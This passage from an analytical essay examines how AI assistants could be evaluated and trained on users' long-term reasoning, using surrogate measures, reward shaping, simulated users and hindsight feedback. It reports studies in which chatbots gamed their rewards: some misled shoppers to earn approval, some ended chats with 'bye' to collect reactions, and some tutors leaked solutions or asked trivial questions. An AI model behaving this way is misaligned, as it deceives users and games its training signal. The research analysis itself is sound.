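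Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox: the treatment improves the surrogate, people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways it can happen, and all of them could occur with an AI assistant:

- The treatment also affects the outcome directly, in the opposite direction. An assistant might get users to try first and then mislead them with a bad explanation.
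- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Careful people may try first and also reason well, without the trying having made them better at it.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some people and changes the outcome in others. A demanding assistant might get strong students to try more often, which they didn't need, while weaker students give up.

### The surrogate index

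Economists have a method for combining several early measures into one prediction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe it for cases in which a new experiment has no late outcomes yet but older records do. It has four steps:

1. Find past records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome for the same people. The records don't have to show who received which treatment.
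2. Use them to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from facts known beforehand, such as age or an earlier test score. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Run the new experiment just long enough to collect the early measures.
4. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and subtract the average in one group from the average in the other.

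The result is an estimate of the long-term effect under three assumptions. First, the two groups must be alike at the start, or alike after adjustment for known differences. Random assignment satisfies this assumption. Second, Prentice's condition must hold for the early measures taken together. Third, people with the same early measures and background must have the same expected outcome in the past records as in the experiment. The experiment and the past records aren't enough to test whether all three assumptions hold, because neither includes both the treatment and the late outcome.

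Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had evaluated the programme in a randomised trial and followed participants for nine years. Over that period, it raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results, built the index from records at three other Californian sites, and used it to predict those results from Riverside's early ones.

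| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Effect predicted by the index (points) | Standard error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while assuming that the early gains would last would have led to a prediction of almost twice the true effect. But with only one quarter of data (top row), the index was off by a factor of nearly six, and its small standard error made the wrong answer look precise. The standard error accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

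Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they had all nine years of data. They recommend that researchers build a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later trials of similar programmes can rely on them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has past records of students who used its assistant and later took a reasoning test without it. In those records, test scores rise by 4 points for each 10-point rise in the share of sessions in which a student tries first. The company then runs a two-week experiment in which a new model lifts that share from 30% to 45%. The index predicts a gain of:

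(45 − 30) × 4/10 = 6 points

Now suppose the new model got this result by declining to answer until the user had typed an attempt. Users soon learn that typing a guess like "maybe 7?" is enough. If real attempts stay at 30% of sessions, the other 15% are token ones, and only real attempts help, the true gain is zero. Some users who used to work through problems may also start guessing instead, which might lower the share of real attempts to 25%. The true effect would then be a loss of 2 points, while the company's dashboard still showed a predicted gain of 6.

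A second early measure might catch this. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well when the adverts are informative, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. Including the time people spend on the seller's website as a second predictor reduces the error. They make the same argument for using several tests as surrogates when teachers might teach to one of them.

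The company could also record whether each attempt contains any working. But if nearly every attempt in the old records did, the company can't learn from them how little a token attempt with no working is worth. It would be applying its formula to behaviour that its data barely included.

The prediction could be wrong even if every attempt were sincere. Suppose half of the 4-point slope exists because conscientious students both try first and do well on tests. Getting other students to try first would then produce a gain of only 3 points.

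### What online platforms have learned

Google's search advertising team described how people learn over time to ignore adverts after seeing many poor ones, which the team called ads blindness (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). In a short experiment, showing more adverts would appear to bring in more money, because users would not yet have learned to ignore them.

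To separate a change in the users from the immediate effect of showing them different adverts, the team gave both groups identical adverts once the experiment was over. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had become used to. The team also tracked this change as it happened by showing the new adverts to a fresh random sample of ordinary users each day and comparing these users with people who had been seeing those adverts for weeks.

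Both designs would suit AI assistants. If a new model keeps asking users what they have tried, they will attempt problems themselves first more often that same day, but this is little evidence about their habits. A developer could switch both groups to the same assistant for a week and see whether the new model's former users still attempted problems first without being asked what they had tried.

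Hohnhold and colleagues then built models that predicted the long-term change in clicking from the quality of the adverts. Each data point required a study of about three months, so the team had what it called "extremely small data". The predictions worked for many changes to the number and ranking of adverts, but changes to the page design were much harder to understand. Google acted on the findings. Over two years it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half, which it found was good for both users and the business.

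The experience of other platforms is fairly encouraging at first sight. Sigerson and colleagues report that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. For example, return visits in the first week can be used to predict later return visits.

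But the exceptions are the cases most similar to AI assistants. Effects tend to reverse when a platform changes the quality of what it shows people. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In a YouTube experiment, demoting "trashy" videos reduced viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months viewing time had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Making an assistant stop flattering users or handing them answers also changes its quality, and users may dislike the change at first.

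The workshop's other warning is that surrogates can stop working once people act on them. One participant described finding that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could easily raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues also report that surrogates work well mainly among experiments of the same kind, so a surrogate learned from notification experiments may be misleading in ranking experiments.

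### Meta's choice of Love reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on a signal that it chose partly for its link to a later outcome. Users of Meta AI could react to a message with a heart called Love, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well each reaction predicted whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot, adjusting for factors such as how many messages the user had sent on the first day. Love had the strongest positive correlation.

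Only about one message in a thousand receives a Love reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train new versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the larger weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than the version trained without the Love reward. It also scored about 16% lower on helpfulness and started ending conversations with "bye", since people often give farewells a Love reaction.

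Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions that users went on to give. This shows only that Meta could predict the surrogate. The evidence that the surrogate predicts retention is the original correlation across users, which may exist because friendly people who enjoy chatbots both leave Love reactions and come back. Han and colleagues don't report whether the versions that received more Love reactions also kept more users, which is the comparison that Prentice's definition requires.

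Even perfect retention data would be a poor guide to users' judgment, because a user who has learned to reason well may need the assistant less, while one who has become dependent on it will come back every day. In Li, Liu and Ye's trial, students made more use of the version that taught them less. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was bad at telling factual replies from false ones, so training a chatbot on it does little to reward replies that leave users with accurate beliefs.

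### When the late outcome is reasoning

The method is harder to use when the long-term outcome is reasoning instead of return visits, mainly because there are no past records of users' reasoning. A platform automatically logs whether each user comes back, so it can check a surrogate against millions of old accounts. But it has no log of how well users weigh evidence without help six months later, so somebody has to test them.

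The workshop's preferred surrogate is an early version of the outcome itself. Here, that would be a short reasoning test that users take without the assistant after a week or two. I expect this to predict the long-term effect better than anything in the chat logs, but it needs volunteers, which makes it more expensive.

Contractor and Reyes's students were ahead on the day and still ahead a week later, which is mildly reassuring about using early measures. The Air Force Academy's records are less reassuring. One professor ranked near the top for students' marks in calculus but last for their marks in later courses. An early test is most likely to mislead when the teacher or assistant has concentrated on what the test covers.

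Prentice's condition suits a treatment that is over by the time researchers measure the surrogate. But as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out, people in many experiments go on receiving the treatment afterwards, and it can keep affecting them. If someone has the same assistant for six months, boredom or growing trust may change how they use it by week ten. Data from the first two weeks can't capture these later effects unless the early pattern continues.

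### Candidate signals in conversations

A company would still prefer signals it can measure in ordinary conversations, because they cost little and cover every user. Six candidates stand out, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Signal | Evidence on a later outcome | What else could change the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting before asking | Goes with higher exam scores | Token attempts, or work on paper that the chat doesn't show |
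| Checking claims | Goes with higher exam scores | A less reliable assistant, which gives users more to check |
| Contesting errors | Goes with higher exam scores | A more accurate assistant, which leaves fewer errors to contest |
| Asking for reasons | Indirect, from a trial of study advice | An assistant that gives its reasons unasked |
| Delegating value judgments | Graders' labels, with no follow-up of users | A change in the kinds of decision users bring |
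| Later regret | A proposal to measure it, without a validation | Luck, or a false belief that the user still holds |

The evidence for the first three measures comes largely from *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026). The researchers read students' chats about their assignments and noted whether each student had tried the problem first, what they asked for, and how they changed their answer afterwards. Students who tried first, checked the AI's replies or corrected its mistakes later scored higher in an exam. An exam score is a suitable late outcome for a course, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to these habits, so the students who had them may already have been stronger.

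In *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026), a study of students learning to program, the weakest performers often pasted in an assignment, received a finished solution, and then did the same again. The strongest students sometimes received an explanation of the concepts even when they too had pasted in the assignment. Ability is therefore correlated with both how students ask and what they get back, so a surrogate index fitted to such records would attribute some of the effect of ability to how students use the assistant.

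Two other studies compare students' behaviour with a test taken soon after the chat. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict Unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) analysed 112 students' conversations with a mathematics tutor, none longer than 40 minutes. Among the 95 students who took the tests before and after, changes in how they sought help predicted their unaided performance. Of the students' substantive messages, 82% were requests and only 2% evaluated anything, so a signal based on evaluation would be missing from most short conversations. *RelianceScope* (2026) sorted 427 stretches of conversation into nine combinations of how students sought help and how they used the reply. In 44% of the stretches, students were passive in both respects. The researchers related the nine patterns to test scores but couldn't draw definitive conclusions about which patterns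 work best.

The experiments on steering learners that Contractor and Reyes reviewed offer some evidence that trying first causes learning, so attempting before asking is the best supported of the six signals, at least for school and university subjects. The experiments don't validate the count of attempts in a chat log, because they changed what learners did but didn't test whether the count predicted how much learners gained.

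The count is also harder to make than it sounds. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) separates students in a proof-writing course who ask for a complete answer from those who want a hint or a check of their own reasoning. Human coders agreed well, on 73 of 80 sessions, but the label describes only the student's first message, and a student may open by asking for a hint and ask for the full proof two messages later. A student who spent half an hour working on paper before pasting in the question will also look as if they hadn't tried.

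How often users contest an assistant's errors depends partly on how many errors it makes. *Learning behavior* found no group of error-correctors among students doing Python assignments, because GPT-4o got nearly all of those problems right. As models improve, corrections will become rarer for reasons unrelated to users' judgment, and a company that rewarded them would favour the less accurate of two assistants. Dividing the number of corrections by the number of errors would help, but the company would have to know where the errors were. The shared test assistant described earlier avoids this problem because it makes the same mistakes with everyone, but it requires people to take a test.

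The nearest evidence on asking for reasons is Gallegos's trial in Chile, but its emails gave students several kinds of advice at once, so it can't show which of them helped. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses an AI judge to read whole conversations and decide whether the assistant did certain things, such as inviting the user to reason. A comparison of options written by the assistant doesn't count as an invitation. The judge assessed the same conversations three times and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. It was less consistent about good behaviour (75%) than about bad (90%). A usable measure needs consistent verdicts, but these verdicts cover only what the assistant did, and a user can ignore an invitation to reason.

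The last two signals matter most for personal advice, where approval seems least trustworthy. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers can flag conversations in which users let the assistant make a value judgment for them, but they can't show whether those users' judgment got worse afterwards. Later regret is one of the outcomes Anderson and colleagues want companies to track. It appears sooner than the results of a six-month test and reflects something users care about, but it also depends on luck, because people can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly and feel no regret about a reckless one that turned out well.

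### What validation would take

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues favour judging a surrogate across many trials. Researchers compare the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome in each trial, then use these comparisons to estimate how often a new treatment would improve one and harm the other. For assistants, each trial would compare two models that behave differently, and researchers would follow the users for months.

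Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in its index, and preferably far more. Ten trials of the size suggested in the previous section, with 2,300 people on each of two assistants, would involve 46,000 people. That is a small fraction of the users of a company that has hundreds of millions, but it is a large number of people to give reasoning tests to.

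Across many small trials, chance differences between groups can make a worthless surrogate look good. If one group happens to include more careful users, it will probably show both more attempts and higher test scores, even if the two assistants are identical. Sigerson and colleagues describe one remedy: split each trial's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance difference can't influence both.

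A company could start with one long trial comparing two assistants and record the conversational signals during it. If users of one assistant tried problems themselves before asking for help far more often than users of the other, but reasoned no better six months later, the company would have good reason to drop that signal. Better reasoning in that group would be weaker evidence for keeping the signal, because the trial would cover only one pair of assistants, and the next model might raise the signal in a way that doesn't improve reasoning.

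## Turning a late outcome into a training reward

A company can learn from a long trial which of two assistants left its users reasoning better. To train on that result, it also has to solve the credit-assignment problem of working out which replies helped, out of the hundreds each user received.

### One score for 600 replies

Someone who sends an assistant six or seven messages a day gets about 600 replies in three months. If she rated them all, the company would have 600 labels, one for each reply. Testing her reasoning at the start and end gives the company only one number, the change in her score, to cover all 600 replies. That change also reflects anything else that affected her score, such as a new job, a statistics course or poor sleep before the second test.

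Suppose that a better way of answering would raise users' scores by 0.1 standard deviations over three months, and that each of the 600 replies a user receives contributes equally. Each reply then adds about 0.00017. On a test with a reliability of 0.65, chance alone typically shifts one person's change in score by about 0.84, or 5,000 times as much. A trial that tests people at the start needs about 920 people per assistant to finish in order to detect the full 0.1. Detecting the contribution of a single reply would take 600², or 360,000, times as many people, about 330 million per assistant.

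Training can reward a habit across many replies instead of scoring each reply separately. A habit such as asking for the user's own estimate first may appear in hundreds of replies to the same person, and its effects add up. It is therefore far easier to use late outcomes to train a few frequent habits than to train the wording of one answer. Even then, Anderson and colleagues warn that training tends to follow whichever signal is plentiful. If a company combined one late score with 600 clicks, the model might still learn mostly from the clicks.

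### Rewarding whole histories

The method that relies most on real outcomes treats the three months as one long episode and gives every reply in it the same reward:

reward for each reply = this user's change in score − the average user's change

Training makes all 600 replies to a user who improved more than average slightly more likely, including the bad ones. Over enough users these mistakes cancel out, because a useless reply appears about as often in good histories as in poor ones. But the estimates have high variance until the number of users is very large.

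A company could instead compare two users' histories and train the model to prefer the one that ended better, as Anderson and colleagues suggest. Suppose one user's assistant had a good habit that raised its user's score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the other's didn't. Chance variation in the test scores gives the difference between the two users' changes a standard deviation of √2 × 0.84, or about 1.18. The user with the better assistant would come out ahead only 53% of the time. Even if the assistants differed only in that habit, the company would need about 1,700 such pairs to reliably distinguish this label from a coin toss.

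Simulated conversations avoid much of this noise because they can be repeated from the same starting point, while a company can't repeat the same three months with a real user. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor by simulating eight complete dialogues about each problem and rewarding each according to how it compared with the other seven. All eight had the same problem and the same simulated student, so the differences came from what the tutor wrote and from chance.

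The delay also makes training slow, because reinforcement learning usually takes many rounds of replies and rewards. A hundred rounds with a three-month wait in each would take 25 years. The company could instead train on one large batch of old histories, but these would contain an earlier model's replies and people's reactions to them, so they would become less informative about the new model as its habits changed.

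Reinforcement learning has improved real students' scores on a late, unaided exam when the algorithm had fewer options to choose from. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the Python course mentioned earlier, which ran for five months at ten high schools in Taipei. Students randomly assigned to practice problems picked by an algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without digital devices than students assigned to a fixed sequence of problems.

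The algorithm judged difficulty from students' interactions with the chatbot, because the exam came too late to guide its choices. The trial therefore used quick signals to make decisions and a late outcome to check them, which seems sensible. The Hechinger Report notes that the students were volunteers and that the gains were larger for beginners. Choosing the next exercise is also a much smaller decision than choosing every word of a reply about someone's career.

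### Predicting the outcome after each reply

A company could depend less on late scores by training a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from a user's history so far. The company would fit the model to old histories with known outcomes, much as it would fit a surrogate index, but would recalculate the prediction after every reply. A reply that raised the prediction would get an immediate reward.

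Careless bonuses of this kind can change what the assistant is trying to achieve. If the company pays for every reply that asks a question, it may get an assistant that does little else. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a way to add frequent rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Let Φ(s) be a number attached to each situation s, such as the value model's prediction. When a reply moves the user from situation s to situation s′, the algorithm adds:

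F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in the prediction. The example below shortens three months to two replies.

| Moment | Prediction Φ | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reply | 0.10 | |
| After a reply that does the user's analysis for her | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| After a reply that asks for her own estimate | 0.11 | +0.03 |
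| After the final test, where Φ is always 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

The extra rewards add up to −0.10, the negative of the starting prediction. That sum would be the same whatever the assistant had written, so the extra rewards can't change which way of answering earns the highest total. If the real test then shows a gain of 0.15, the total reward is 0.05. The extra rewards still give the algorithm an early indication that the second reply was better than the first.

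The guarantee depends on the last row. If the company stops waiting for the test and trains on the predictions alone, the −0.11 disappears and the rewards add up to 0.01, the final prediction minus the first one. The assistant then gets more reward by producing whatever transcript the value model rates highest. Any error in the value model, such as crediting the assistant for a user who was careful to begin with, becomes part of what the assistant is trained to pursue.

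Even with the real test in place, the guarantee covers which behaviour is best in principle, but not how quickly training finds it. A poor value model can push training in the wrong direction for a long time, and only the scarce, noisy test scores can correct it. The value model would also need to be extremely precise. A prediction that was off by 0.01 would be very accurate by the standards of psychology, but the error would be 60 times the average contribution of a reply in the earlier example. Shaping also doesn't help anyone choose the outcome because, as Anderson and colleagues say, it helps with credit assignment and not with specification.

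There is some evidence that predictions made during a conversation are more useful than a single verdict at the end. Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, used a related quantity from reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the predicted value of a situation and r is any reward received between that situation and the next. Lin and colleagues had a language model write feedback after each turn instead of computing these numbers. The feedback included a guess at the user's next emotion and a forecast of whether the conversation would succeed, and another model used it to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

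They tested this on writing database queries for a user who explained the request bit by bit. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 0.333 with the original instructions, 0.388 after feedback on whole conversations and 0.408 after turn-by-turn feedback. Letting the rewriting model also see earlier instructions and feedback raised accuracy to 0.477. The gain from turn-by-turn feedback alone was modest, in a task where a computer could check the final query immediately.

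### Simulated users

Simulated users remove the wait altogether. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant to consider where a conversation was heading. For each possible reply, another language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward was the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

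The score R was higher when the final document, code or answer was closer to a reference solution and when an AI judge rated the conversation as engaging. It was lower for longer conversations.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies a program with steps the user never asked for, such as removing common words. Another asks which splitting tool the user wants and how the program should handle errors. A reward for the helpfulness of single replies scored the first reply higher, but its program was wrong. The second reply's questions led to correct code, so it scored much higher when the simulation covered the next two or three turns.

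In simulated conversations, the trained assistant solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 11.0% before training. In a study with 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked more often when it should have answered, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

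CollabLLM can reward a good question for the answer it leads to later, which solves a credit-assignment problem. But its "long-term" means a few turns, and participants in the study rated a document and a conversation that together took them about half an hour. The method still aims for user approval and a good result achieved with the assistant's help. A company could replace the reward R with a measure of the user's later reasoning only if it could simulate how the conversation affected the user.

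The choice of simulator matters even in short conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants. The assistant trained against a language model role-playing a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, so training produced no improvement that people could detect. The assistant trained against a model fitted to real users' messages won 58%.

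During training, AI judges had given increasingly high scores to the first assistant's conversations with the role-playing simulator. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulator's predictable messages, since real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. Using a larger model as the simulator helped when it was fitted to human messages, but not when it was role-playing. Wu and colleagues also used role-played users and still got better ratings from people, so these simulators can be useful, but success with a simulator is weak evidence of success with humans.

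### Tutors trained on students' answers

Tutoring researchers have come closest to training on what a person can do after a reply. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a mathematics dialogue. For each reply, a model of the student estimated the probability that the student's next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o scored the teaching from 1 to 10. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained a small open model to prefer replies with higher combined scores.

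After training, the tutor's replies had a predicted 0.65 chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. Its teaching scores were almost the same as GPT-4o's. But the predictions came from the same student model that supplied the reward, and Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students their most important limitation. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. Both preferred the trained tutor on average, but their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

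The trained tutor raised its score mainly by asking easier questions. In one dialogue, a student must calculate the profit on 50 dozen strawberries. GPT-4o explains the profit on half a dozen and asks for the new total, and the student model predicts a 59% chance of a correct answer. The trained tutor asks for $50 divided by 2, for which the predicted chance is 84%. Smaller steps are often good teaching, but dividing $50 by 2 correctly is weak evidence that the student could solve the whole problem alone.

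Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had the simulated student retry the original problem after the dialogue ended. When they rewarded the tutor only for the student's success, the success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over its level before the dialogue, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues. The student could copy that solution because it answered with the whole conversation in view, so the test measured aided performance rather than learning. In one version, adding a penalty for poor teaching, which included giving away answers, reduced the share of dialogues with a leaked solution to 10.6%, and the success rate rose by 25.3 points.

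These tutors had several advantages that a general assistant lacks. A mathematics problem has a known answer, the lesson concerns one skill, and the student can try a similar problem minutes later. Schools also hold many records of learners' attempts, which researchers can use to build simulators. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK schools. Pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small, but it measured real pupils' success on new problems without a wait of months, which is harder to do when an assistant helps someone decide whether to leave a job, because there is no similar problem to test them on next.

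Simulated students are also less like real ones than their fluent messages suggest. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real pupils had written at the same points in mathematics dialogues. Where a pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1, simply told to act like a student, made the same error about 2% of the time. The best of four simulators that the researchers had trained on pupils' messages did so 8% of the time. A tutor trained on such students therefore practises on mistakes that its real pupils mostly don't make.

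Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tackled this in *StudentSim* by building a separate simulator for each of 60 learners of chess, English or mathematics. They trained each simulator first on data from many learners, then on the individual's own records. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the player. Experts rated a chess tutor trained on one of these simulators higher than a tutor trained on GPT-5.4's imitation.

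Yang and colleagues also measured how readily the simulators responded to teaching, and the chess simulators switched to the recommended answer in 91% of cases. This measure counts a correct answer as success whether or not the real person would have understood the advice, so a simulated student that always followed advice would score 100%. The 91% therefore doesn't show how closely the simulators match real players. For training a tutor, it would be more useful to know which explanations fail with which learners.

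### Ratings given after the outcome

Hindsight feedback measures a person's approval after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which simulates the consequences instead of waiting for them.

Their argument starts from two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is how well the user expects things to go, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is how well a separate model of the world expects them to go:

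foresight value = expected benefit according to the user's beliefs

hindsight value = expected benefit according to the world model

An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. One costs $1,438 and certainly has it. Another costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed in the shop's data, and under the world model, it has a 30% chance of being 8K. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that doesn't meet the requirement as −1, and a suitable one as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

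If the chatbot falsely says that the cheaper set has 8K, the shopper buys it and expects a benefit of 1. The lie's hindsight value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1), or −0.40. If the chatbot is honest, she buys the more expensive set. There is a 30% chance that she could have had 8K for $1,010, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1,010/1,438), or 0.91. The lie therefore scores slightly higher than honesty on foresight but much lower on hindsight.

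The training procedure has five steps:

1. The chatbot receives the details of three products, some of them incomplete. The simulated shopper has a requirement and can't see most of the details.
2. The shopper talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The world model reveals the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The shopper compares two such experiences, from two different shops, and picks the better service.
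5. The developer trains the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the world model. In the comparison condition, the shopper chose between the shops without step 3. For one of the chatbots trained that way, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit to shoppers fell to −0.71. When the chatbot was trained with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the method still worked with a fairly crude world model.

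Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot questions from a short menu, and decided whether to buy. Participants then rated the service. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

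| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. This is some of the clearest experimental evidence that per-turn approval can miss a later harm, though the delay was short, as the median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes 54 seconds. The purchases were also imaginary, the researchers supplied the requirement, and the outcome was a product feature that the shop could simply disclose.

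Liang and colleagues also report a failure that the simulated outcome didn't expose. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentions only a suitable model at $950 and leaves out a $770 one that also has adjustable racks. The customer buys the $950 model and learns that it meets her requirement, so she has no reason to complain, even though she paid $180 more than she needed to.

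Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the user's true benefit as the simulated future gets longer, but their proof also shows that the simulation might have to be long. With a discount factor γ and N further steps of simulation, the omitted future could account for up to a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible total. If each week counts for 1% less than the one before, 26 weeks of simulation leave out up to 0.99²⁷, or 76%. This matters little for a television whose main fault shows up on the first evening, but it could matter much more for better judgment, which might bring a small benefit every week for decades.

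### When the outcome is a change in the user

Liang and colleagues mainly argue that the chatbot can't use persuasion to improve the simulated outcome of a purchase. The conversation influences which television the shopper buys, but not how many pixels that television has. The world model can therefore simulate the consequences of the purchase without using the conversation as input. Even if the world model is sometimes wrong, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper.

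This doesn't carry over directly to users' reasoning, because the outcome is now a change in the person that the assistant's replies are supposed to cause. If the simulator didn't take the 600 replies as input, it would predict the same reasoning whatever the assistant had written, so every reply would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. Including the replies would let the simulator distinguish good ones from bad ones, but it would also let the assistant influence the prediction. Replies that only led the simulator to predict better reasoning would get as much reward as replies that taught people something. Liang and colleagues kept the outcome independent of the conversation to prevent this.

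Part of the argument still holds if the simulated user, after months with the assistant, makes forecasts without its help and real events settle them. The assistant can't change who wins an election, so making the user confident about the wrong candidate would lower the score. But the simulation also has to predict what forecasts a real person would make alone after reading those 600 replies, and that prediction isn't independent of the assistant the way the election result is.

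That prediction is much harder than the one in the shopping experiments, where the simulator predicted which of four options a person would choose after hearing a recommendation. In a separate check by Liang and colleagues, the simulator's choices matched people's 95% of the time. It also picked the same shop as the majority of participants in all ten scenarios tested, though ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true rate of about 75%. RLHS also assumes that the conversation doesn't change the shopper's preferences. Months of conversation could change what a user values, including what she would regret, which creates the incentives to influence users that the next section discusses.

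### Simulating months of change

None of the studies above tested a simulator's predictions about people over months. Suh and colleagues limited conversations to five messages from the user, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues limited theirs to 16 turns. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues measured whether simulated pupils gained knowledge as real ones did, but only from one turn to the next. Yang and colleagues' simulators predict a learner's individual responses, but someone who can imitate a chess player's current moves may be unable to predict how the player will improve over six months.

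A simulator could also look accurate over months and still be useless for training. Suppose it predicts that no user's reasoning score will change. If people's scores six months apart have a correlation of 0.65, its predictions will also have a correlation of 0.65 with the real results. But it predicts the same scores whichever assistant people use, so the company can't use it to compare the assistants' effects.

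A fair test of the simulator would use long trials in which researchers had randomly assigned people to different assistants. The simulator would receive the users' first test scores and conversations, but not their final scores, and would predict which assistant did better and by how much. Random guessing would pick the better assistant in one trial 50% of the time, but in all of five trials only about 3% of the time. A company would therefore have to pay for several long follow-ups before it could trust a simulator to replace the next one.

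## What happens when the measure is optimised

Passing that test would still show only that a simulator works on assistants that nobody had trained to score well on it. There are usually easier ways to raise a score than improving someone's reasoning, and an assistant could learn them in training.

Once the score is optimised, it may stop tracking reasoning, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The assistant also has an incentive to influence users in any way that raises the score, because its reward depends on their state months later. A better test makes the score harder to game, but this influence could do harm even if the test were perfect. For instance, an assistant might improve people's reasoning by frightening them into practising every evening.

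### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect test. Anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for luck, so the winner is usually less good than it looks. If the errors follow a bell curve, the size of the disappointment is predictable:

expected true lead = measured lead × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

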